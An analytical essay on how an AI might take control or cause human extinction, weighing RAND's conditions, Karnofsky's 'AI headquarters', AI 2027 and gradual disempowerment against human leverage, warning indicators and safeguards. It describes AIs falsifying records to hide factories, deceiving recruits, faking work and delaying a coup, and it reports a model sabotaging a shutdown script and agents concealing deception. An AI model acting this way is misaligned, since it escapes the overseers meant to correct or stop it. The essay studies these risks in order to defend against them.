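A large industrial project can attract attention even if no one inside it talks. RAND's greenhouse-gas plan would need factories, raw materials, electricity and transport on a huge scale. Suppliers would see the orders, tax offices would see the sales, and competitors would wonder who was buying so much. Storing the gas would take an enormous number of tanks, and if it were released gradually instead, anyone with suitable instruments could measure it in the air.

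False data could hide some of this. An AI that controlled a factory's records could understate its output, but the false figures would have to agree with the records of suppliers, shippers and power companies, and with air measurements by scientists in many countries. A mismatch with any of these independent sources could expose the false figures.

A smaller project would be much harder to notice. RAND's pandemic scenario is less exposed to this objection because a laboratory needs far fewer people and supplies than a chemical industry. However, those few people would tend to be experts, who are more likely to understand what they are making. The AI would therefore find it hard to keep a project small while also hiding its purpose from the workers, since work that is easy to disguise as an ordinary job tends to need factories that everyone can see.

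Outsiders could also see the factories without recognizing the plan. If the gas had a legitimate use, they might mistake the growth for a booming business, just as they might welcome an AI that runs a chip factory. Vermeer's proposal to restrict the most potent warming gases would help, because inspectors who found a plant making them in quantity could shut it down without working out why it was making them.

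## Whether an AI could take control while it still needs people

RAND's maintainer condition applies to killing everyone. A takeover could leave engineers, chip technicians and truck drivers alive and at work, so an AI could rule them without any robots of its own. If its rule were permanent, that would still be an existential catastrophe.

However, whether the AI needs people still matters somewhat, because its rule would have to be permanent to be an existential catastrophe. An AI that depends on its subjects can lose power when they stop cooperating, and people can recover from a tyranny that falls after 30 years. Suppose a revolt has the same chance $r$ of succeeding each year that the AI still needs people, and no chance after that. The AI's rule then lasts through $n$ years of dependence with probability $(1-r)^n$.

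| Yearly chance of a successful revolt | 10 years of dependence | 50 years of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 61% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% |

Cotra's timetable for self-sufficient AI is close to the shorter period, and Lee's is close to the longer one. If the AI always needed people, even a 1 percent yearly risk of a successful revolt would eventually end its rule. An AI could therefore take control while it still needed people, but to keep control permanently it would have to stop needing them or make revolt impossible.

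### Rotterdam, 1940

The Existential Risk Observatory criticises RAND for asking how an AI could kill everyone, because it thinks an AI could take control without doing so. Conquerors rarely kill all the inhabitants of a territory they want. They show enough strength, and disable enough of the defence, to make the rest give in. The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed 1,150 people. The Netherlands had nine million inhabitants, and about one death for every 7,800 of them was enough to make it surrender.

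The ratio is misleading because it leaves out the German army, which had invaded the Netherlands four days before the bombing and was ready to occupy it. German bombing also killed about 43,000 civilians in Britain in 1940 and 1941, which as a share of the population was roughly seven times the Dutch toll. Britain didn't surrender, because the Germans couldn't get an army across the Channel. An AI that could only make threats from a data centre would be in a similar position to Germany's against Britain. To occupy a country, it would need robots, or people willing to act as its soldiers and police.

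The German occupation of the Netherlands supports the Observatory's claim that an AI could take control first and cause extinction later. The Germans relied on Dutch officials, police and railways to murder about 100,000 Dutch Jews, roughly three quarters of the country's Jewish population. But people surrender because they expect to be safer. If they knew that an AI meant to kill them all, they would have nothing to gain by surrendering, so the AI would have to hide that aim or not have it yet.

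### AI systems that seize power

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky adopts the deliberately strange premise that people keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity. He asks whether the systems would win. Winning means they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, so extinction is only one possible result.

Karnofsky's AIs needn't be cleverer than a skilled person working remotely. Their advantage is in numbers, because a company that has trained an AI can use the same computers to run copies of it. If training takes $C$ operations and one copy uses $c$ operations a second, the computing that trained the AI could run

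$$N = \frac{C}{c \times 3.15 \times 10^{7}}$$

copies for a year, where the last number is the seconds in a year. Karnofsky takes $C = 10^{30}$ and $c = 10^{14}$ from an older forecast by Cotra for AI in about 2036. That gives some 320 million copies, or about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. They could then earn money and rent more computers.

Because people could still switch off the data centres, the AIs would need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers and build weapons. They might recruit human allies through deception, threats or promises of good treatment later, and have them rent the buildings. The headquarters would look like an ordinary business to the authorities. AIs could also fake evidence that they were doing their assigned work while using a company's servers for their own plans, or make a deal with a government.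 As the headquarters grew, people would lose too much by attacking it, and AIs elsewhere could eventually join it in an open conflict.

Karnofsky thinks a huge population of AIs might fit into a fairly small space, possibly underground. The electricity supply would be harder to hide. The forecasters Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a 2024 chip performs about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, and their imagined data centres draw about 800 watts per chip. At that speed, one chip could run four of Karnofsky's AIs, so a headquarters with 3 million of them would need 750,000 chips and 600 megawatts, the output of a large power station. More efficient chips would need less power, but somebody would still have to repair the cables and pumps. Karnofsky doesn't argue that the AIs would keep people working, but the plan he describes allows for it, because a business that looked ordinary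 could hire electricians.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues imagine a takeover in more detail in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from 2025. Its version without a slowdown goes roughly like this:

| When | What happens | Why the AI needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2027 | researchers suspect an AI of working against them, but a committee votes 6–4 to keep using it | for permission to run, and all physical work |
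| Late 2027 | the AI designs a successor loyal to itself, which becomes an adviser to senior officials | people could still switch it off |
| 2028 | the successor controls its company's computers and begins to transform the economy | to approve its plans and build the first robot factories |
| Mid-2030 | it releases biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors | it no longer does |

In the scenario, people probably have their last plausible chance to keep control in December 2027, about two and a half years before the killing. The AI considers a coup then but holds back because people could still switch it off. It gets their cooperation by giving excellent advice. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the scenario as roughly their single most likely course of events, though their median forecasts are somewhat later.

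In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said that a company with superintelligent AI would at first pay millions of people to build things for it. These workers could be unskilled, because an AI watching through their phones would tell them where each part goes. The company would also convert car factories to make robots, mining machines and machine tools, and the robots would gradually take over the building work. In this account, people do the maintenance voluntarily, for wages, until machines replace them.

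*My response to AI 2027* (2025) objects that people would also have the new AI powers that the scenario gives to only one side, and that the biological attack is far from certain to work. Better defences would make it harder to kill everyone, but by 2030 in the scenario, governments take advice from the AI they would need to defend against. The objection is stronger earlier in the scenario, if people have other capable AIs they can trust. Karnofsky rules this out by assuming that all the AIs cooperate with each other, but he offers no evidence that systems from rival companies would.

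### People who hand over control

Control could also pass to AI without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because these systems need people. Another version, *Position* (2025), appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning.

Their argument begins with work. Wages make up about 60 percent of American economic output, and consumer spending about 70 percent. Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages, so companies make what workers want. If AI becomes cheaper and better at most jobs, a company that insists on human staff and human decisions will lose business to one that doesn't. As people lose their jobs, they lose wages and the power to strike, and companies have less reason to make things for them.

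Governments would also need their citizens less. They now depend on citizens for taxes, but they could fund themselves with AI profits instead, as some states do with oil revenue. These oil-funded "rentier states" can be less responsive to their people. Every government also needs soldiers and police, who might refuse an order, and automated forces would remove that limit.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI and sharing out the money would move the problem to the state, because people would depend on the government for their income while the government no longer depended on them. Culture could make things worse, because AI systems could keep spreading an ideology that was bad for everybody, whereas in the past an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them.

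People might remain rich but have little say in what happens, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. This could cause human extinction even if no AI intended it.

Being useful might stop protecting people before automation is complete. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before the last tasks are automated. Rising wages would therefore be weak evidence that people's bargaining position was secure.

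### Who would lose control?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that most people could lose power this way, but probably not everyone. When wages disappear, income goes to the people who own the machines. If AIs earned wages, people could tax those wages, or competition among copies might push them down to the cost of running the AIs. The few dozen people in charge of the leading countries and AI companies would also have strong reasons to keep control, and honest AI advisers could warn them if they were losing it. The essay's guess is that every human losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

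In *Also very rough response*, an online discussion of that essay, some of the paper's authors reply that someone can formally own something without really controlling it. For example, Britain's tax office still collects money in the King's name, but he has very little say in how the government spends it. Another participant answers that kings gave up their powers after wars, revolutions and executions, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one.

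The discussion also gives reasons why leaders might fail to protect themselves. They would have to agree on how to divide the benefits of cooperation, and there may be no obviously fair split. Some might accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for leaving everything to an AI afterwards. Leaders who refused such a deal could fall behind those who took it.

The critics are right that the paper gives little detail on how the last powerful people would lose control. If these few dozen rulers kept control, everyone else would still have lost control of the future. Whether that was an existential catastrophe would depend on whether the rulers alone count as humanity. And if they relied on AI that was less loyal than it seemed, it might eventually take control from them.

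*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that the problems would develop slowly enough for people to deal with them as they arose. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) similarly complains that gradual scenarios treat society as passive. Textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. These examples of resistance make a smooth, unopposed decline less likely. They are weaker evidence about who would win, because the machine-breakers' direct effect was mostly short-lived and their employers could still use the machines.

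### Thousands of workers or tens of millions

How much power people kept would depend partly on how many of them AI still needed. Cotra and Lee agree that the number today is probably in the tens of millions, though this is a guess. They disagree about an economy where robots do most of the work.

Cotra suggests that such an economy might have millions of robots and only thousands of people. The people would need no special training, because they would wear cameras and earpieces and the AI would tell them what to do. Lee expects that an AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything cheaply. But he thinks it would take far more than thousands of people. His first guess is tens of millions, though he later says he doesn't know whether it would be millions or hundreds of millions.

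His reason is that the work is spread across many places. Robots might do 99 percent of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody has to be at that mine for the other 1 percent. Other workers have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables. Suppose an economy has 500,000 sites, each with 20 full-time jobs, and robots can do 99 percent of the work. The remaining 1 percent amounts to 100,000 jobs. But if every site needs one person present day and night, and each person works 40 hours a week, the economy needs about 2.1 million workers.

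That figure falls further, to about 105,000 people, if faults don't need immediate repair and one travelling worker can look after 20 nearby sites. Lee is therefore probably right about systems that are far apart and need help at once, but Cotra's number is more plausible for an AI that has stocks of spare parts and has chosen compact, accessible sites. Such an AI could also give up most of today's economy, since it wouldn't need to supply billions of customers.

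Cotra thinks the number of people an AI would need matters because an AI that needed only hundreds or thousands of helpers could rely on a small group of defectors or people acting under threat. An AI that needed tens of millions would have to govern something like a country.

### Strikes, sabotage and the power switch

The main objection to the idea that an AI could take over this way is that workers it can't replace can refuse to work. Lee doesn't think people would put up with taking orders through an earpiece. Workers could also damage equipment or cut off the electricity. One participant in *Also very rough response* notes that even terrible governments have mostly not killed a large fraction of their citizens, and credits this to the citizens' economic value.

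A strike needs numbers, though. If the AI needs $W$ workers and $P$ people are able to do the work, a strike stops it only when the share who refuse exceeds

$$1 - \frac{W}{P}.$$

Suppose the AI needs 50 million workers. If only 60 million people have the skills, a strike succeeds once more than 17 percent of them refuse to work. If the AI can coach any of the world's 5 billion working-age adults through the job, 99 percent would have to refuse. Workers therefore have power mainly because they are hard to replace. Technicians who can fix a particular chip-making machine have a great deal of power today, but they would lose much of it if the phone coaching that Kokotajlo describes worked.

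About 30,000 Dutch railway workers went on strike in September 1944, during the same occupation that the Observatory cites. The Germans could still run the trains they needed with their own crews, and they blocked food shipments to the west of the country in retaliation. An AI could similarly replace strikers with robots and, if it controlled deliveries, punish them by blocking their food.

Workers would also have to act together. Someone who strikes alone loses her income or worse and achieves nothing, so each person has a reason to wait for the others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to help governments predict unrest and stop it before it spreads. In a gradual transfer of power, people might not agree that they had a reason to strike, because each step would have brought cheaper goods or better services.

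Some people would take the AI's side. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare a rogue AI to Hernán Cortés, who escaped from the Aztec capital, formed alliances with its enemies and destroyed it with a mostly native army. An AI could likewise help one country against another. Jedlička expects a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs and investments depend on the technology, and an opposing movement of people who have lost work or independence to it. The loyalists would probably include many of the people who run data centres and power stations, whose refusal to cooperate would matter most.

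Sabotage needs fewer people than a strike. If one worker in 1,000 damaged something each year, an AI with 50 million workers would face 50,000 attacks a year, but one with 5,000 workers would face only five. It could guard against sabotage much more easily with a small, closely watched workforce. Cutting the power would be faster than sabotage, if people controlled the switch and were willing to use it. They would hesitate if hospitals, food deliveries and water pumps depended on the same AI, and the more work they had handed over to it, the more a shutdown would hurt them.

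All these forms of leverage would therefore be strongest early on. People could use them to keep the right to switch systems off, or to limit how many robots an AI controls. If they instead accepted higher pay to build the machines that replace them, they would give up their bargaining power when it was greatest.

### Measuring the dependence

Cotra's proposed map of AI production could also track how many people could disappear without affecting production. To settle her disagreement with Lee, the map would have to record where the necessary workers are and how long each site can run while waiting for a repair. It should also record how many other people could do each job. A drop from 50 million necessary workers to 40 million would matter less than finding that novices coached by an AI on their phones could replace most of them. Researchers could test this by giving unskilled volunteers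 broken equipment and an AI coach.

For the gradual path, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also propose tracking the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes and how much money it spends unsupervised. The critics' view would be supported if AI's share grew but human owners could still redirect the profits and overrule the decisions. If there were signs that owners approved whatever their systems proposed because they could no longer judge it, that would support Kulveit and colleagues.

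Karnofsky's argument depends on whether AIs from different companies help one another against people or report one another, which developers can already test in experiments. Labour disputes also show whether an employer can keep operating with AI when its staff walk out. A power company that has given work to AI could try running without it for a week. If it failed, its staff would learn that they could no longer take the work back at short notice, while there was still time to retrain them.

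## How the steps combine and whether people would notice in time

Extinction by RAND's route can't be more likely than the least likely of its four conditions. It could be much less likely, depending on how the conditions affect one another.

### Multiplying the conditions

With the same letters as before, the chance that all four conditions hold is

$$P(O)\;P(C \mid O)\;P(M \mid O, C)\;P(D \mid O, C, M),$$

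where the bar means "given". If the conditions are independent and each has a chance of 0.5, the result is $0.5^4$, or about 0.06. If the first has a chance of 0.5 and each later one has a chance of 0.9 given those before it, the result is $0.5 \times 0.9^3$, or about 0.36. Both results are compatible with an even chance for each condition taken alone. Two people could therefore agree about every single condition and still differ almost sixfold about the whole.

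People tend to overestimate how likely long chains of events are, because details make a story more convincing. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States was to break off relations with the Soviet Union the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher figure, although two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. A detailed story about an AI takeover could mislead readers in the same way.

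Multiplying the steps as if they were independent can cause the opposite error. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him even odds at each, and arrived at about 2 percent. Trump won the nomination, which doesn't by itself prove the estimate wrong, but a candidate who clears the first few hurdles is probably stronger than he looked and more likely to clear the rest.

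The same skills might get a very capable AI past several of RAND's hurdles. The rogue system that Axios describes uses much the same skills to evade oversight, copy itself and resist shutdown. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI could hack banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and use the money to hire people, so skill at hacking would also get it human help. Deception could give it control of weapons. In one of RAND's nuclear scenarios, as The Sociable describes it, an AI feeds decision-makers manipulated technical data until they launch. An AI that no longer needed people to maintain it would also have less reason to spare them, so meeting that condition could make it more likely to aim for human extinction.

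Other connections between the steps make the AI less likely to succeed. The more factories it controls, the harder they are to hide, and a clumsy early attempt could lead people to restrict every later system. The conditions must also hold at the same time. If an AI in 2035 has the goal of human extinction, but robots cannot replace human workers until 2060, that AI may no longer exist by then.

Assuming the steps are independent is therefore a poor default, but nobody has evidence for 0.9 either. The result also depends heavily on the starting figure, the chance of an aim that leads to extinction. If that chance is 0.05 and the later conditions stay at 0.9, the result falls from 0.36 to about 0.04.

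Even if all four conditions hold, the plan could still fail. According to The Sociable, RAND's report says that an engineered pathogen might not need to stay more than 99 percent lethal if someone also launched nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres. Combining methods would make success more likely, but the AI would need control over both the pathogen and the weapons.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that researchers have publicly put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent, 20 percent and sometimes far more. These figures can't be used to check the arithmetic above because they are for AI catastrophe in general, which could include many outcomes that don't require RAND's four conditions.

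### How much warning people would get

RAND also argues that an extinction threat would develop slowly enough for people to respond. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that this is partly because each scenario would be immensely hard to carry out, and the AI would have to hide its actions long enough to succeed. The Existential Risk Observatory sees this argument as a "wait and see" approach and calls it "quite irresponsible".

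The claim that people would notice in time is strongest for the greenhouse-gas plan, which might take a decade. It is weaker for a pandemic, because the disease could spread around the world in weeks. People would get a long warning only if they noticed the preparations, but those could fit in a few laboratories.

For an industrial build-up, the warning depends on how fast the industry grows and how early people notice. If capacity doubles every $T_d$ and people notice when the AI has a share $s$ of what it needs, the time left is

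$$t = T_d \log_2 \frac{1}{s}.$$

| Share built when people notice | Doubling every year | Doubling every month | Doubling every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 years | 6.6 months | 6.6 weeks |
| 10% | 3.3 years | 3.3 months | 3.3 weeks |
| 50% | 1 year | 1 month | 1 week |

The yearly doubling that Binder estimates would give people years to act if they noticed early. The weekly doublings that Davidson and MacAskill discuss would give them less time than most governments need to pass a law. RAND's claim therefore depends partly on industrial growth being slow, which is disputed.

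People could also see the growth and mistake it for a business boom. The factory that made the system dangerous would look like the ones built before it, because the danger would come from what the whole system could do without people.

According to The Debrief, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" AI risks, which are sudden, from "accumulative" ones, which gradually weaken a society's resilience until a critical event causes an irreversible collapse. She sees no inherent reason to think accumulative risks are less likely than decisive ones. This is a reason to study accumulative risks, though not evidence that such a process is happening. It also shows that a slow threat could still arrive without a clear warning.

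Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. But in September 2026 he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Loss of control could come long before extinction, or without it. But RAND's claim offers little reassurance if a slow process leaves people unable to respond from early on.

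Warnings may also go unheeded. Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios, but attention is not a decision to do anything. Officials can have a sensible reason to hesitate. Suppose a real threat has a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising in a given year, and an alarm system would catch it 90 percent of the time but also has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each year. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the threat is real is only

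$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 0.02.$$

Shutting down a power grid on those odds would be hard to defend, although inspecting a data centre would not.

In the July 2026 incident at the AI Security Institute, it took three days to notice the problem and less than an hour to stop the agents. The response was quick because the people who received the alarm also controlled the computers. In a wider crisis, those would usually be different people.

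### A rehearsal for a crisis

RAND has simulated such a crisis in a two-hour exercise that starts when people already know something is wrong. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months from spring 2025, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen current or former US government officials and 33 analysts played senior officials who had to advise the president.

In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. A week later, investigators find that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories. They don't communicate or reveal any motive.

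The participants first had to decide whom to blame. If China had attacked, they would treat it as an act of war and try to deter a move against Taiwan, but if an AI had escaped control, they would need China's help to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, so a wrong guess could turn their most useful partner into an enemy. Some steps made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres the attacker might have reached.

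They also wanted to switch off the most dangerous machines and leave the rest running. In all four runs they doubted that the government could do this. It would need to know which machines were in use and where, and get help from their manufacturers, some of them abroad. Some participants suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, since an attacker might have disabled any software switch. Others worried about security and civil rights.

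By the second half, many thought the agents had spread so far that an effective response might be almost impossible. Proposals ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications network too, so officials might not be able to coordinate. Two groups discussed asking the public to destroy dangerous machines, but some members objected that people might wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

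The exercise is better evidence about planning than about the likely outcome. Smith and colleagues decided in advance that the agents had spread worldwide, and nobody tested a real shutdown. But if experienced officials had to invent a response during the meeting, the country probably didn't have a good one ready, and without one, more warning time would help much less.

### Signs for each condition

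Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, propose seven indicators of loss of control: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without authorisation, pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, and gradually drifting from safe behaviour. These mostly concern an AI's aims and how it treats people. Other proposals, such as Cotra's map of the tasks that people still do in AI production, give signs for the two physical conditions.

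| Condition | Possible signs | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | models that scheme, resist shutdown or pursue the wrong goal | badly worded instructions |
| Physical control | AI with a standing connection to controllers; plants that staff can no longer run by hand | owners saving money |
| Independence from maintainers | data centres and power stations that run without staff; robots that repair robots | successful automation |
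| Persuasion and deception | models that recruit helpers, target vulnerable users or behave better when watched | an agent trying too hard to finish its task |

Shutdown resistance shows how hard such signs are to interpret. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs so it could continue its task. Telling models more clearly that shutdown took priority made sabotage less common, but some still did it. Confusion about which instruction mattered more probably explains some of this behaviour, but the rest is harder to explain.

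A data centre without staff is also an ambiguous sign, since even Microsoft's sealed underwater one depended on people on land. It would be more worrying if robots replaced broken parts and the power stations and parts factories supplying the data centre could also run without people. An operator could test how much a site depends on people by keeping staff out for a month and recording every call for help.

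### Warning levels and the record of 2026

To turn their indicators into an alarm, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a scale modelled on systems such as Britain's terrorism threat levels. In outline:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0: baseline | no indicators anywhere |
| 1: low | indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2: medium | isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several studies that find the same behaviour |
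| 3: high | a consistent pattern across different uses, or two or more indicators together |
| 4: severe | widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5: emergency | control has failed, corrections don't work, and harm is occurring at scale |

They took no position in February 2026 on the current level. Incidents since then are hard to place because the scale combines where the behaviour occurred with how serious it was. The agent that invented identities to get malicious code approved was taking part in a test, which suggests Level 1. But it deceived and manipulated real people and hid what it had done. Such concealment belongs to Level 4, though AISI has identified no resulting harm. Level 3 seems the fairest rating. The Mexican intrusion counts for less on this scale because a person chose to attack.

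In February, the International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, although they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. The summer's incidents add evidence about how agents behave when nobody is watching closely, but they don't overturn that conclusion, since staff could still switch the agents off.

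Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge three weaknesses in any such alarm. Control might fail in a way that nobody foresaw, an AI might already be in wide use by the time it reached Level 4, and it might act faster than people could respond. The scale also doesn't measure physical independence, which matters for RAND's argument. An AI at Level 5 could still need human electricians, while obedient AI could automate every mine and power station with the scale still at Level 0. In the second case, the maintainer condition would be met before anyone had a reason to raise the alarm.

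### Breaking a step

RAND's plan needs every condition, so weakening one can make the whole plan much less likely. In the example that gave 0.36, reducing one of the later chances from 0.9 to 0.1 lowers the result to about 0.04. The best safeguards are those that a more capable AI couldn't easily get around, because the same capability might defeat several weaker safeguards at once.

| Measure | What it makes harder | Main cost |
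|---|---|---|
| Manual fallbacks | control of physical systems | extra staff and regular practice |
| Limits on AI's authority over critical systems | control of physical systems | slower or dearer operation |
| Specialised robots | physical control, independence from maintainers | lost flexibility and sales |
| Emergency plans | completing the plan after discovery | drills, false alarms, disruption |
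| Fewer nuclear weapons, less potent gas | killing everyone | weaker deterrence, lost industrial uses |

Manual fallbacks and limits on authority work best together. An operator who can run a waterworks by hand can disconnect a suspect AI without stopping the water supply, while one who can't will be tempted to leave it connected. Both measures cost money every year and bring no visible return until something goes wrong, so a competitor without them can charge less. Owners are more likely to keep them if regulators require everyone to have them.

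Vermeer and colleagues recommend giving robots only the hardware and software their jobs need. A hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid. They would also keep robots out of the most sensitive places, such as military command centres, and they suggest that mobile robots receive software updates only by cable at authorised charging stations. Under their proposal, a malfunctioning robot would first avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, and finally move somewhere safe to wait for repair.

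The cable rule would stop someone from hijacking a robot over the air, but not an attacker who had corrupted the manufacturer's own update. Specialisation is harder to defeat, because a software update can't add hands to a vacuum cleaner. It also keeps people in the economy, since somebody has to do the work that narrow machines can't. But customers would pay for a general-purpose robot that could do that work. Vermeer and colleagues find few if any restrictions on combinations of robot capabilities that carry no economic cost. They also warn that inspectors would struggle to check large numbers of machines or catch makers who ignored the rules.

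Emergency plans would save time once people discover that they have lost control of an AI. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. It recommends that developers set and rehearse rules for raising the alarm, and that governments protect employees who report problems and consider making incident reports mandatory. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it.

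A plan can reduce the harm from false alarms by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. A weak signal might justify an inspection, a stronger one might justify isolating a data centre, and only overwhelming evidence might justify a wide shutdown. Participants in RAND's exercise wanted estimates of the side effects before choosing a response, because cutting off power or communications could itself kill people. A national shutdown switch would also need careful protection, since an attacker could use it to cause the blackout that officials feared.

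Cutting nuclear arsenals would leave any attacker with fewer weapons. RAND estimates that launching every existing warhead would probably leave survivors, so the cuts would reduce the chance of extinction mainly by making combined attacks harder. Governments that rely on the weapons for deterrence would want proof that their rivals were disarming. Limiting the most potent warming gases would address the scenario RAND found closest to a true extinction threat, but electricity companies use some of these gases to insulate equipment, and chipmakers use others to etch circuits. Better pandemic surveillance is easier to justify, because it would also help against natural outbreaks.
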